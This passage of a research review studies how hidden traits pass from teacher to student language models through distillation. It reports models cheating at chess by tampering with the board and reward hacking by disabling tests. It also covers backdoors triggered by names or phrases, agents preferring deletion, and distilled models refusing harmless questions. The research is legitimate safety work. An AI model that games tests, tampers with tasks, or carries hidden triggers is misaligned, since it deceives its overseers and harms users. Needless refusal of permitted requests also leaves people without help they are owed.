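| Test | Trained vector | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Function, whole-number inputs ($R^2$) | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Function, every input raised by a half ($R^2$) | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Function, inputs spelled out in words ($R^2$) | −0.13 | 0.16 |
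| Letter counts from 0 to 10 | 48.8% | 59.8% |
| Letter counts from 11 to 15 | 0.0% | 11.1% |

The vector does as well as the student on the kind of function input it was fitted to, but much worse on other kinds. In letter counting, it does worse than the student throughout. A single constant shift therefore doesn't reproduce everything the student learned. Similarly, the digit networks that could change only their biases never learned to read digits.

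This is weaker evidence about the inside of the student than it looks. The function vector came from 16 passes over labelled whole-number examples, so it could fit their peculiarities, while the student never trained on such examples. That could explain some of the difference in the second and third rows, rather than any limit on what one vector can express. Blank and colleagues tested preferences more directly by cancelling the student's own shift and measuring how much of the trait remained. Nobody has reported that test for these skills, so the student might, for instance, have learned several constant shifts in different layers.

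### An inclination to cheat

Dubiński and colleagues used a chess benchmark to test a property closer to real misbehaviour. In the benchmark, a model plays against an engine and can win only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the board position. They searched for a steering vector that made the teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, cheat, and with this vector it won 90.6 percent of its games. Three students then learned to match the teacher's most probable tokens on 100,000 number sequences.

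The students tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games and won 43.2 percent. The untrained model tried to cheat in 10.9 percent. Students of an unsteered teacher, or of teachers steered with random vectors, cheated in at most 7.3 percent, so training on numbers doesn't erode honesty in general. Each of the three students played only 64 games, but their rates (62.5, 62.5 and 50.0 percent) are all far above the controls.

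Cheating at chess takes many steps, but the property that passed to the student may be simple. The teacher differed from the student by one constant vector, the case that Blank and colleagues' account covers best. The student acquired the inclination to tamper with a game but did not need to learn how, since the untrained model already tried to in about one game in nine. The random function is therefore better evidence that complicated properties can pass. The chess result matters because a simple inclination can lead a model to misuse abilities it already has.

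### Answers to a benchmark

Knowledge of test answers has passed through logits before. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) trained a teacher on the test questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult four-option science questions. The student, a two-layer version of BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned from the teacher's logits on different questions, taken from medical exams. It then answered 73.94 percent of the GPQA questions correctly. Without the contaminated teacher, the same model scored 25.76 percent, about the same as guessing.

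A two-layer BERT cannot work through graduate-level science, so the student must have recovered the teacher's memorised answers from the teacher's responses to other questions. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* reports the same effect with random labels, which have no underlying pattern to learn. With three possible labels, students trained on the teacher's probabilities got about 50 percent of the remaining examples right, against about 30 percent for students trained only on the labels.

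In their 2026 study, Mansurov and colleagues go further and claim that benchmark knowledge passes through sampled text, even through number sequences. They fine-tuned some Qwen and Gemma teachers on 448 GPQA questions, including all 198 in the Diamond set, and others on the training questions of ARC-Challenge, a school science test with 1,172 separate test questions. Students trained on 3,000 number sequences or 3,000 answers to ordinary questions, using either the text or the logits. When four students trained on the text of number sequences, their average GPQA score rose from 26.25 to 29.42 percent.

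That gain is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing gives 25 percent and, with 198 questions, luck alone typically moves a score by about 3 points. Training on number sequences might also change a student's score regardless of the teacher's training. To check this, Mansurov and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on the outputs of a clean teacher that had no benchmark training. The table gives the benchmark teacher's advantage over the clean one, in percentage points.

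| What the student trained on | GPQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Number sequences, text | 1.52 | 8.87 |
| Number sequences, logits | 1.01 | 3.50 |
| Ordinary answers, text | 5.05 | 8.02 |
| Ordinary answers, logits | 4.04 | 7.68 |

After training on the text of number sequences, the benchmark teacher's student got 59 GPQA questions right, three more than the clean teacher's student. The untrained student got 52. Two unrelated students with the same true ability would often differ by ten questions, the largest difference in the GPQA column, so these results don't show that test answers pass through numbers.

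On ARC, by contrast, the student probably did inherit something from the benchmark teacher. It beat the clean teacher's student by 8.87 points, or 104 questions, which is more than four times the gap that luck with the questions would typically produce. Part of the gap arises because the clean teacher's numbers made its student slightly worse, but the benchmark teacher's student also beat the untrained model by 6.31 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so it is unclear how much such scores vary between runs.

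The students may have inherited some general competence at science questions, or a better habit of choosing letters. They could not have inherited the answers, because the teacher had never trained on the ARC test questions. The benchmark training had taught the teachers to reply with a single letter, and the evaluation compared the probabilities that each model gave to the options. A small model can lose marks by favouring one letter regardless of the question, so a student that inherits a more even treatment of the letters would score higher without knowing any more science. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that preferences for particular answer letters passed through unrelated data in 7 of 8 models, with shifts of up to about 10 percentage points. In the random-function experiment, too, sampled text carried the answer format but none of the knowledge.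 Counting how often each student chose each letter would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

The Gemma students gained almost nothing on ARC, with changes between −0.94 and 0.77 points. Their teacher may simply have had nothing new to pass on, since it scored 88.57 percent after its benchmark training, slightly below where it began. Mansurov and colleagues instead suggest a ceiling effect, because Gemma-4B already scored 89.42 percent before distillation. That doesn't explain the result for the smaller Gemma-2B, which started at 77.82 percent and had plenty of room to improve.

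The Gemma students have no clean-teacher comparison, and neither does the Qwen student with the same starting weights as its teacher. Mansurov and colleagues left out the same-weights comparison because the clean teacher and the student would be the same model. That is a good reason when training on logits, because the student would have nothing to learn. But a model trained on a finite sample of its own text still changes a little, and the experiments on animal preferences used such students as controls. The evidence for the benchmark claim therefore comes mostly from Qwen3-0.6B, which does not share its teacher's weights, so one would not expect hidden transfer to be strongest there.

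### Refusing on a cue

In the other half of the study, Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger and to behave normally otherwise. They tried four triggers, and the teachers refused at least 98.5 percent of requests that contained one. Each student then trained on the same four kinds of data as before, with no triggered prompts. The table gives the refusal rate on triggered prompts, averaged over the four students and four triggers.

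| What the student trained on | Refusals on triggered prompts |
|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 2.2% |
| Number sequences, text | 2.1% |
| Ordinary answers, text | 1.3% |
| Number sequences, logits | 9.9% |
| Ordinary answers, logits | 31.0% |

Training on sampled text passed on essentially none of the behaviour. The highest refusal rate from training on logits was 85.5 percent, in a Gemma student with the same starting weights as its teacher. Other researchers had designed that trigger to survive distillation, so the result is a poor guide to ordinary triggers. With the other three triggers, training on logits from ordinary prompts produced refusal rates between 6.5 and 46.0 percent. Students that shared their teacher's starting weights refused more than the others, but they were also larger, so the effects of starting weights and size can't be separated.

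These figures show that a conditional behaviour changes the teacher's distribution even when the trigger is absent. Otherwise, the student could not have learned anything about the behaviour from logits on prompts without the trigger. Training the teacher to refuse on a cue must have slightly altered its probabilities on other prompts, and the student learned from those changes.

The students may have learned something vaguer than the teacher's rule. The teachers always refused with the same sentence, which no student produced. Mansurov and colleagues used another language model to count refusals in any wording. Some students replied that they did not understand the question, or that the trigger must be a mistake. A student that generally tended to refuse odd-looking prompts would behave the same way. The study did not replace the trigger with other odd strings, which would be necessary to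 rule this out.

Sumit and colleagues did include unrelated strings, and some of their teachers refused almost as often on these as on the real trigger. When the training prompts contained no triggers, their students' refusal rates for the trigger and for the other strings differed by at most 0.4 percentage points, even though part of the training used logits. This does not contradict the 85.5 percent, because Sumit and colleagues counted only the teacher's exact sentence, and the students of Mansurov and colleagues would all have scored zero by that measure too. Neither study found a student that inherited the exact behaviour from data without triggers.

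When triggered prompts do get into the training data, a backdoor in the student may not come from the teacher. Sumit and colleagues trained some students on the same prompts, but with the refusal as the answer to triggered prompts and human-written answers to the rest. In two of three model families, these students learned the behaviour for one kind of trigger about as well as distilled students did. Without such a comparison, an auditor who finds the same backdoor in a teacher and its student can't conclude that the student inherited it.

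### French replies to some names

Dubiński and colleagues found a student that did inherit a behaviour along with the condition that triggers it. They fine-tuned teachers from Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name and in English when it contained a male name or no name. The teachers answered in French 95.5 percent of the time when the name was female and 0.0 percent of the time otherwise. Three students, each with its own teacher, then learned to match the teacher's probabilities on about 90,000 number sequences, which contained neither names nor French.

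The three students answered in French on an average of 23.5 percent of prompts with female names (15.0, 16.8 and 38.8 percent individually) and never on the other prompts. They also followed the rule for female names that the teacher had not trained on (20.2 percent) and for a new way of phrasing the prompt (17.3 percent). Each test used 400 questions, so a true rate much above 1 percent on the other prompts would almost certainly have produced some French.

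The students inherited more of the backdoor than their visible answers showed. Dubiński and colleagues also measured how much a female name, compared with a male one, raised the log-probability of the French version of an answer relative to the English version. The difference averaged 12.0 for the students and 42.1 for the teachers. A difference of 12.0 multiplies the odds of the French version by about 160,000, yet the students still answered most prompts with female names in English. In some runs with other settings, the shift was measurable although no French ever appeared. A test that only counts triggered answers can therefore miss a backdoor that might become visible after a little more training.

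The proof for the digit networks suggests how number sequences could carry such a rule. As the student's weights move towards the teacher's, part of that change may link names to French. The student could not learn the link from number sequences if it were stored entirely in weights that are never used for numbers.

A student can inherit a triggered behaviour without the trigger. In an informal experiment, *Can you transfer a backdoor with subliminal learning*, a Llama teacher had learned to talk about owls when a prompt began with a certain word. Students trained on its ordinary answers, with mentions of owls removed, named the owl more often than control students did, but the trigger word, if anything, lowered the rate. The teacher had sometimes mentioned owls without the trigger, so the students may have inherited an ordinary preference for owls. *Can you transfer a backdoor with subliminal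 learning* suggests detecting backdoors by training a student on a suspect model's outputs and looking for behaviour that no longer needs its trigger. That would work only for backdoors that sometimes act without their trigger, and the French students show that some backdoors remain conditional after distillation.

### Why the trigger results differ

On the face of it, Dubiński and colleagues passed a trigger through number sequences and Mansurov and colleagues mostly failed to. But their experiments had little in common:

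| | Refusal | French replies |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fixed words or numbers | Any female name |
| Number sequences | 3,000 | 90,000 for logits, 4.5 million for text |
| Weights trained in the student | All | LoRA additions only |
| Average rate from logits on numbers | 9.9% | 23.5% |
| Rate from text of number sequences | 2.1% | 8.5% |

An experiment has isolated the effect of only one of these differences, the training signal. Mansurov and colleagues gave both kinds of student identical prompts and answers, and changed only whether the student learned from the text or the logits. On ordinary prompts, students trained on logits refused more often than those trained on text in all 16 combinations of student and trigger.

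The amount of data probably matters a lot, especially for sampled text, which reveals the teacher's probabilities only gradually. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a student on the text of number sequences, it produced its first French answer after about 3.4 million examples, over a thousand times as many as Mansurov and colleagues used. The French rate reached 17.0 percent, then fell to 8.5 percent by the last checkpoint. Mansurov and colleagues' failure to pass on refusals through text is therefore weak evidence of what a larger set would do. However, the run by Dubiński and colleagues also used a different kind of teacher, with a steering vector instead of fine-tuned weights, and a different LoRA configuration. Nobody has varied the number of examples for a trigger while keeping everything else the same.

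The training set-up seems to matter. The 23.5 percent came from students and teachers with rank-8 LoRA on the attention layers only. When both had rank-8 LoRA on all layers, the rate of French never exceeded 1.0 percent, and raising the student's rank to 32 did not increase it. With rank 1 on all layers, the rate was 3.5 percent. This agrees with the experiments on animal preferences, where more tightly restricted students inherited more from small datasets. But Dubiński and colleagues usually changed the teacher and the student together, so it is unclear whether the restriction matters in the teacher or the student.

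Mansurov and colleagues trained every weight on only 3,000 examples. Under these conditions, even a simple preference has hardly ever passed through numbers. Training a student of an animal-loving teacher in the same way as the refusal students would have been a useful check. If that student had also failed to pick up its teacher's preference, the missing refusals would be evidence about the training, not about triggers in particular.

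The remaining factor is the breadth of the trigger. No experiment has isolated it, because the four triggers in the refusal experiments were all fixed words or numbers and the French experiments had only one kind of trigger. Breadth could plausibly matter because a pretrained model can already distinguish female names from male ones and write French, so the teacher's training only had to connect two abilities the model had, probably through weights that many other inputs also use. The response to one rare string could depend more on how the model processes that string, and other prompts would reveal less about that. A fair comparison would train a broad trigger and a narrow one into otherwise identical teachers, attach the same behaviour to each, and distil both teachers at several data sizes.

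## Reward hacking and unsafe habits after data filtering

The students that learned to cheat at chess trained on number sequences, which is not a realistic way to build a product. Developers normally distil a teacher on the tasks they want the student to perform, and they try to remove bad examples first. If the student still misbehaves, it may have inherited a hidden trait. But it may also have imitated bad examples that the filter missed, or fine-tuning may have weakened its good habits, which can happen even with harmless data.

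### Cheats that pass the tests

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a small environment in which they could count it exactly. The model must combine some given numbers into a formula that equals a target. It can edit two files, one that holds the puzzle and one that tests the answer. If $R_{\text{proxy}}$ is 1 when the test passes and $R_{\text{true}}$ is 1 when the formula really solves the original puzzle, a hack is any attempt with

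$$R_{\text{proxy}} = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad R_{\text{true}} = 0$$

For example, the model might change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the test so that it always passes.

Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a common way to filter such data. But o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and the filter kept cheats that passed while removing honest failures. About 1.2 percent of the remaining attempts, or some 190, were hacks.

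After training on these attempts, the students hardly ever hacked. The habit appeared only during later reinforcement learning, when Qwen2.5-7B ended up hacking over 96 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning alone had not taught it to hack. Llama-3.1-8B never picked up the habit. Khalifa and colleagues also tested three small models, keeping the dataset at 2,000 attempts and varying the share of hacks. Hacking began later with 5 percent than with 10 or 20 percent, so the effect depended on the hacks as well as the fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always disabled the test, one of the tricks o4-mini had used. This is ordinary imitation, but a developer who tested the student straight after distillation would have missed it.

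### Honest answers from a cheating model

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested filtering out the hacks themselves. Their model had learned to hack in the company's production training environments and had become misaligned more broadly. They removed the episodes that contained hacks and distilled the rest into a student. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) report in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that this filtering did not remove the misalignment.

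MacDiarmid and colleagues could not tell whether the student had inherited a hidden trait or had learned from hack-related reasoning that the filter missed. The difference matters because a stricter filter could remove the reasoning but not the hidden trait.

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Ariana Azarbal and colleagues show how much effect such reasoning can have. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one wrong test case, so a solution could pass every test only by making an exception for that case. When a system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to make such exceptions, it hacked 28 percent of the time. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem and kept only honest ones, using a language model as judge and then checking by hand. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these 146 examples without the system prompt.

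The trained model hacked more often than before on new problems of the same kind. It hacked less when the training examples included the system prompt. Every final answer in the data was honest, but half of the reasoning mentioned the tests, and 32 percent stated an intention to pass them. In one example, the model considers "a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations" before it writes the correct function. Training without the system prompt evidently taught the model to think about hacking without being asked.

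To check for hidden transfer, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with. But every model hacked more than it did when trained on examples that kept the system prompt. The researchers conclude that the effect is not purely subliminal. The models might still be related closely enough for some hidden transfer, since they all come from one company. Training on the code without the reasoning would be a more direct test, which several readers of the post suggested and Azarbal agreed would be valuable.

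Filtering seems to work better before the model has learned to hack. *Steering RL Training* reports that an accurate monitor can curb hacking during reinforcement learning without reducing performance, for instance by excluding flagged hacks from training. In that setting the model never gets a reward for hacking, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues filtered the output of a model that had already learned to hack.

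### Agents that prefer to delete

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, studied agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response, until it chose deletion in over 80 percent of such tasks. This teacher then wrote 400 short plans for 60 kinds of safe task, such as recording the results of a load test. Dang and colleagues discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 word patterns, including "delete", "purge" and "clean". They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining plans.

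The test had 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which the student could delete something, archive it or flag it for review. Over three training runs, the students chose a destructive action first in an average of 35.5 percent of trials, compared with 1.2 percent for the untrained model. The rate varied widely between runs (59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 percent).

Two controls show that part of this increase is unrelated to deletion. Students of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks chose destructive actions 16.4 percent of the time. Students of a teacher trained on the original 150 tasks, with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible one, did so 6.9 percent of the time. The untrained model writes plans of about 65 words with three or four tool calls, while the fine-tuned teachers write about ten words with one call. A student that learns to choose a single action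 immediately will sometimes choose deletion.

Dang and colleagues therefore built an environment that executes the agent's actions and lets it look things up before it acts. The controls then fell almost to the level of the untrained model, at least in their first actions:

| Model | Destructive action first | Something destroyed by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student, random-task teacher | 5.1% | 5.4% |
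| Student, reversible-action teacher | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student, deletion teacher | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The remaining 20-point gap in the first column is good evidence that the students inherited a preference for destructive actions. General damage to their abilities is an unlikely explanation, because the students scored about as well as the untrained model on tests of knowledge and mathematics and nearly always obeyed explicit instructions not to delete.

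The evidence that the preference passes between different models is weaker. In the simpler test, where nothing was executed, students whose teacher was of another size or family gained between 9 and 15 points, no more than the 15 points added by training on random harmless tasks. The executed environment gives better evidence of transfer between sizes. There, a 3-billion-weight student of the 8-billion-weight teacher destroyed something in 40.9 percent of episodes, against 25.0 percent before training. In a smaller test with shell commands, a Qwen student used the Llama teacher's favourite command first 45 percent of the time, up from zero. Neither of these last two results has a control for the student's own model.

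A teacher trained to delete only when a trigger phrase was present passed on nothing, like most of the refusal teachers whose students trained on text. But the deletion teacher had learned its rule rather weakly.

### What the filter leaves behind

In the three runs, the filter removed 84, 39 and 68 percent of the deletion teacher's plans, and at most 3 of 400 from either control teacher. Some kinds of task lost all their plans, leaving only 22, 52 and 38 of the original 60 kinds. What survived therefore depends on where the teacher mentioned deletion.

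Suppose a teacher writes 200 plans about files and 200 about reports, and mentions deletion in 90 percent of the file plans and 10 percent of the report plans. Filtering out the plans that mention deletion leaves 20 file plans and 180 report plans. Each remaining plan is harmless, but anyone who knows the original mixture can work out that the teacher tends to delete files. Reading the plans one at a time would not reveal this. Dang and colleagues also had a language model look for any hint of deletion, and it removed only one more plan. Students trained after this extra check chose destruction 41.8 percent of the time, slightly more often than those trained without it.

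We know that selection alone can give a model a trait, as it did with the owl preference drawn from Stack Exchange answers. With the same scoring method, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, made a student reply in Spanish, although its training data contained none. Their explanation starts from an approximation for the probability of an answer $r$ to a question $p$ under a system prompt $s$:

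$$\ln \pi(r \mid p, s) \approx \psi(p, r) \cdot \phi(s)$$

Here $\psi$ turns each example into a vector and $\phi$ does the same for each system prompt. Most examples have nothing to do with Spanish but still lean very slightly towards or away from it. Suppose these leanings average zero across 20,000 examples and are typically about 0.01 in size. In a random half, they nearly cancel, leaving a total of about 1 in either direction. In the half that leans most towards Spanish, they add up to about 80. Hu and colleagues confirmed that the method can also instil more flattery or misalignment than training on a random subset does.

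This doesn't settle what happened to the deletion students. Aden-Ali and colleagues choose examples that lean towards the trait, while a keyword filter removes those that lean towards it most openly, so it isn't obvious that filtering should push a student towards deletion at all. The filter may leave few examples in which an agent handles files and accounts harmlessly, so that little in the data counteracts whatever else favours deletion.

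If the figures for the three runs are in the same order throughout, students became more destructive the more plans the filter removed from their data. A similar tendency appeared in 8 of 10 sets of runs, but it was not statistically significant. Filtering may not be the cause, because a teacher with a stronger preference would also lose more plans and might pass on more of the preference anyway. With Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion weights, the filter kept most of the plans, yet the students chose destruction 33.1 and 22.8 percent of the time, up from 3.8 and 6.6 percent before training, so heavy selection is not necessary. A direct test would be to train a student on a neutral model's plans for only those tasks that survived the deletion teacher's filter, but nobody has reported one.

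Ordinary imitation is not a good explanation either. After filtering, the deletion teacher's plans contained less drastic actions on average than the reversible-action teacher's plans, so a student that copied them should have become more cautious.

Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, removed individual steps instead of whole records, so no task disappeared. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 records of agents at work, with harmful steps such as shutting down another agent's process, and then deleted those steps. Dixit trained Llama 3.3 70B on the records and tested how often it leaked confidential information in a fictional scenario:

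| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Ordinary public tool-use records | 7.3% |
| Gemini's records, harmless from the start | 15.5% |
| Gemini's records, harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Gemini's records, harmful steps included | 24.9% |

The rise from 4.6 to 7.3 percent gives a rough idea of the damage from fine-tuning on any tool-use data. The further rise from 15.5 to 24.6 percent must come from originally asking Gemini for harmful records, since neither of the datasets behind those two figures contained the harmful steps. The generating model also matters, because harmless records written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet led to a rate of only 11.0 percent.

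Dixit concludes that the harmful tendency is spread throughout the records, but a student could simply have learned carelessness by imitation. The filter's instructions also told Gemini to remove steps that checked permissions or resource availability, but to leave the list of available tools unchanged. Many of the filtered records may therefore show agents that could have checked whether an action was allowed and never did. The leaking rates also come from a single scenario prompt. Scores on broader safety benchmarks fell by similar amounts for all the fine-tuned models, so they would not have revealed the difference.

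Some kinds of training use no teacher-written text that could be filtered. Askin and colleagues made teachers misaligned on one narrow type of task and distilled them on harmless prompts into students with the same starting weights. The misalignment transferred more strongly under on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text, than through text the teacher wrote. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that a judge's trait transferred to a student that received only the judge's scores for its own answers. The transfer stopped when they removed the difference in score between a judge with the trait and one without it.

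### Reasoning models made by distillation

The distilled models that people use raise the same question on a larger scale. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared four distilled models from DeepSeek with ordinary chat models from the same families. DeepSeek had made the four by fine-tuning smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its large reasoning model, R1.

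| Measure | Chat models | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral prompt | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Toxicity, prompt that forbids it | 13.5% | 13.8% |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral prompt | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Stereotyped answers, prompt that invites bias in general | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Private data leaked after examples of refusing | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Private data leaked after examples of leaking | 96.5% | 49.7% |
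| Harmless moral questions refused | 0.5% | 32.0% |

Toxicity hardly changed, stereotyping at least doubled, and leaks of private data fell. On a separate set of harmful requests, the safety score dropped from 80 to 20 percent.

Kini and colleagues suggest that distillation may have passed on or amplified the teacher's biases. Their comparison with chat models can't establish this, because those models were not the students' starting points. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek built two of the four students from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which are not the chat versions, and documents no safety training for them. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that the distilled models it examined had no reinforcement learning stage.

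The students may therefore comply with harmful requests because nobody trained them to refuse, not because they inherited recklessness or lost an earlier caution. R1 itself had safety training, but if few of the 800,000 examples involved harmful requests, its refusals had little chance to reach the students. In that case, distillation filtered out a trait the developers would have wanted to keep. *Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports that distillation weakens internal representations related to safety, which also suggests the loss of safe traits more than the inheritance of unsafe ones.

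Not every kind of training on worked reasoning produces these changes. Kini and colleagues also tested three models that other developers had fine-tuned on smaller collections of reasoning examples. Their toxicity on neutral prompts was 41.9 percent, and they leaked private data 82.7 percent of the time even after seeing examples of refusing. Finding out why stereotyping doubled in DeepSeek's students would require testing R1 and the students' actual starting models on the same questions, then training those starting models on similar reasoning from a different teacher.

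## Attempts to pass on skills without unwanted traits

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt discussed what a company could do if it suspected a very capable model of having bad aims, perhaps because the model's training had rewarded a lot of cheating. The company could take a weaker model that nobody suspects and train it to imitate the capable one on carefully chosen tasks. If the weaker model learned the skills without the aims, the company would have a capable model it could trust.

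The main attraction of distillation is that the company controls the data. When it first trained the capable model, it had to use whatever text and practice tasks worked, even if some of them taught cheating. That model can then produce examples cheaply on almost any subject. The company can train it not to cheat on some set of tasks, collect its work on those tasks and discard any examples in which it still cheats. Greenblatt expects that distilling the results of reinforcement learning back into the base model would cost very little compared with the reinforcement learning itself, so the company could try many versions. Reproducing what a model learned in pretraining would cost more, but Greenblatt is unsure how much.

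Greenblatt considers such techniques only mildly to moderately promising. The examples might contain sabotage too subtle to notice. The student might also learn to predict the teacher so well that it misbehaves in the same rare situations, even if none appeared in the data. If the company later improves the student with more reinforcement learning, the bad aims might return.

Bruce Lee, who led the experiments on removing Korean and multiplication, is more hopeful. In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee argues that a student with fresh weights learns what the teacher pretends to be, because it builds its internal structure from the teacher's outputs alone. If those outputs show only safe behaviour, the student might not learn a hidden unsafe tendency. Lee calls this account speculative, and it relies on the early finding that hidden traits don't pass between models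 with different starting weights.

That finding has exceptions, as the Pythia and OLMo students showed. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) report another in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*. They told a Qwen teacher that it was a particular model, such as GPT or Claude, removed all the models' names from its outputs and trained a Gemma student on the rest. With enough data, the student ranked the assigned identity first in all five cases, though for GPT and Claude this took 100,000 examples.

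The version of Greenblatt's proposal that needs the least compute is even more at risk of passing on unwanted traits, because its student is the base model, which has the same starting weights as the teacher. A student with fresh weights would avoid this problem but would have to relearn everything. Several groups have therefore looked for ways to keep the shared starting weights and block the trait during training.

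### Liminal training

Yanagisawa and colleagues devised liminal training, the defence that had little effect in Kitkana and Arora's digit networks. It adds a penalty for moving away from the base model. With $\theta_0$ for the base model's weights and $\theta$ for the student's, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; t) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\theta) + \lambda(t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}(\theta_0 \parallel \theta)$$

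The first term is the usual loss on the teacher's text. The second is the KL divergence between the base model's and the student's next-token probabilities, added up over the same text. Here $t$ runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. In the main experiments, which made three passes through the data, the weight of the penalty was

$$\lambda(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & t \le \tfrac{1}{3} \\[2pt] \tfrac{3}{2}(1-t) & t > \tfrac{1}{3} \end{cases}$$

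The penalty therefore has full strength during the first pass and then fades to nothing.

A simplified case shows what the penalty does. Suppose that both terms use the model's ordinary probabilities (Yanagisawa and colleagues flatten them in the penalty with a temperature of 2) and that the student has unlimited data. If the teacher's probabilities are $p_T$ and the base model's are $p_0$, the student that minimizes the loss has probabilities

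$$q = \frac{p_T + \lambda p_0}{1 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the best student is halfway between the teacher and the base model. If the teacher writes a 3 at some position 60 percent of the time and the base model 40 percent, the best student writes it 50 percent of the time. When $\lambda$ reaches zero, the best student again imitates the teacher perfectly, including the trait. The final loss therefore doesn't rule out the trait, and any lasting protection has to come from the path the student takes during a limited amount of training.

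Yanagisawa and colleagues tested five models with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights, each taught by a copy of itself that was prompted to love a particular animal. Ordinary training on number sequences raised the probability of naming the animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points, and liminal training raised it by 0.2. In a second setting, the teacher wrote step-by-step solutions to problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset, and the researchers kept only correct solutions that didn't mention the animal. All figures in the table are gains in percentage points.

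| Model | Trait, ordinary | Trait, liminal | Maths, ordinary | Maths, liminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.07 | 0.03 | 28.7 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.03 | −0.11 | 14.9 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 | −0.14 | 12.5 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.86 | 0.32 | 34.8 | 27.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 13.32 | 4.14 | 23.9 | 25.4 |
| Average | 3.32 | 0.85 | 23.0 | 22.2 |

On average, liminal training removed about three quarters of the trait and lowered mathematics scores by less than a point. But Gemma accounts for four fifths of the average trait gain under ordinary training, so the average mostly reflects Gemma's results. Gemma also kept a good deal of the trait. With a wolf-loving teacher, its probability of naming the wolf rose from 3 to 57 percent under ordinary training and still reached 23 percent under liminal training.

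Llama fell 7.3 points short in mathematics. Its datasets were small, at 77 to 269 solutions per animal, and a student that spends a third of a short run under the full penalty may have too little time left to learn. Dataset size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma had similarly small datasets for five of its eight animals and did slightly better with liminal training on all five.

The averages for number sequences hide large changes in both directions. In Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary training raised the probability of "eagle" from 0.5 to 52 percent when the teacher loved eagles, but lowered the probability of "elephant" from 26 to 4 percent when the teacher loved elephants. With liminal training, these probabilities were 0.5 and 28 percent. These results are better evidence than the drop in the average from 3.0 to 0.2, because they show that the penalty kept the student's preferences nearly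 unchanged whether ordinary training raised or lowered them.

It is less clear how well the protection lasts. Yanagisawa and colleagues describe their trait figures in the text as averages over all of training, but in the captions of their detailed tables as values at the end. Averaging favors a method that holds the student near the base model for the first pass, which is a third of the run. Even if the student acquired the full trait immediately afterward, its average would be a third lower. The actual reductions are much larger, so the effect is real, but a student's preference could still have been rising at the end even if its average was low.

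The gain in mathematics is also weaker evidence of skill transfer than it looks. The teacher and student are the same model and differ only in the teacher's prompt, so the student can hardly have learned any new mathematics. It more likely learned to lay out its reasoning and put the answer where the test requires it.

### When the penalty applies

One experiment did use a more capable teacher. GPT-4.1 nano solved the GSM8K problems in French, and Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on the solutions. Yanagisawa and colleagues then asked the student questions in English. The trait, answering in French, isn't hidden, since every training answer displays it, but the experiment clearly shows how the timing of the penalty matters. The French figures are averages over training.

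| Penalty | Answers in French | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Liminal | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |
| Rising from zero | 4.3% | 41.2% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |

Part of the untrained student's 5.5 percent comes from mistakes by the program that identified the language, so a student at that level may write no French at all.

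Without a penalty, over 90 percent of the student's answers were in French within the first 100 steps. With a penalty during only the first pass through the French solutions, French answers stayed rare on average, even after two more passes without the penalty. The student also kept about nine tenths of the gain in mathematics. Something about the start of training evidently determines whether the student generalises the teacher's habit, but Yanagisawa and colleagues did not identify the mechanism.

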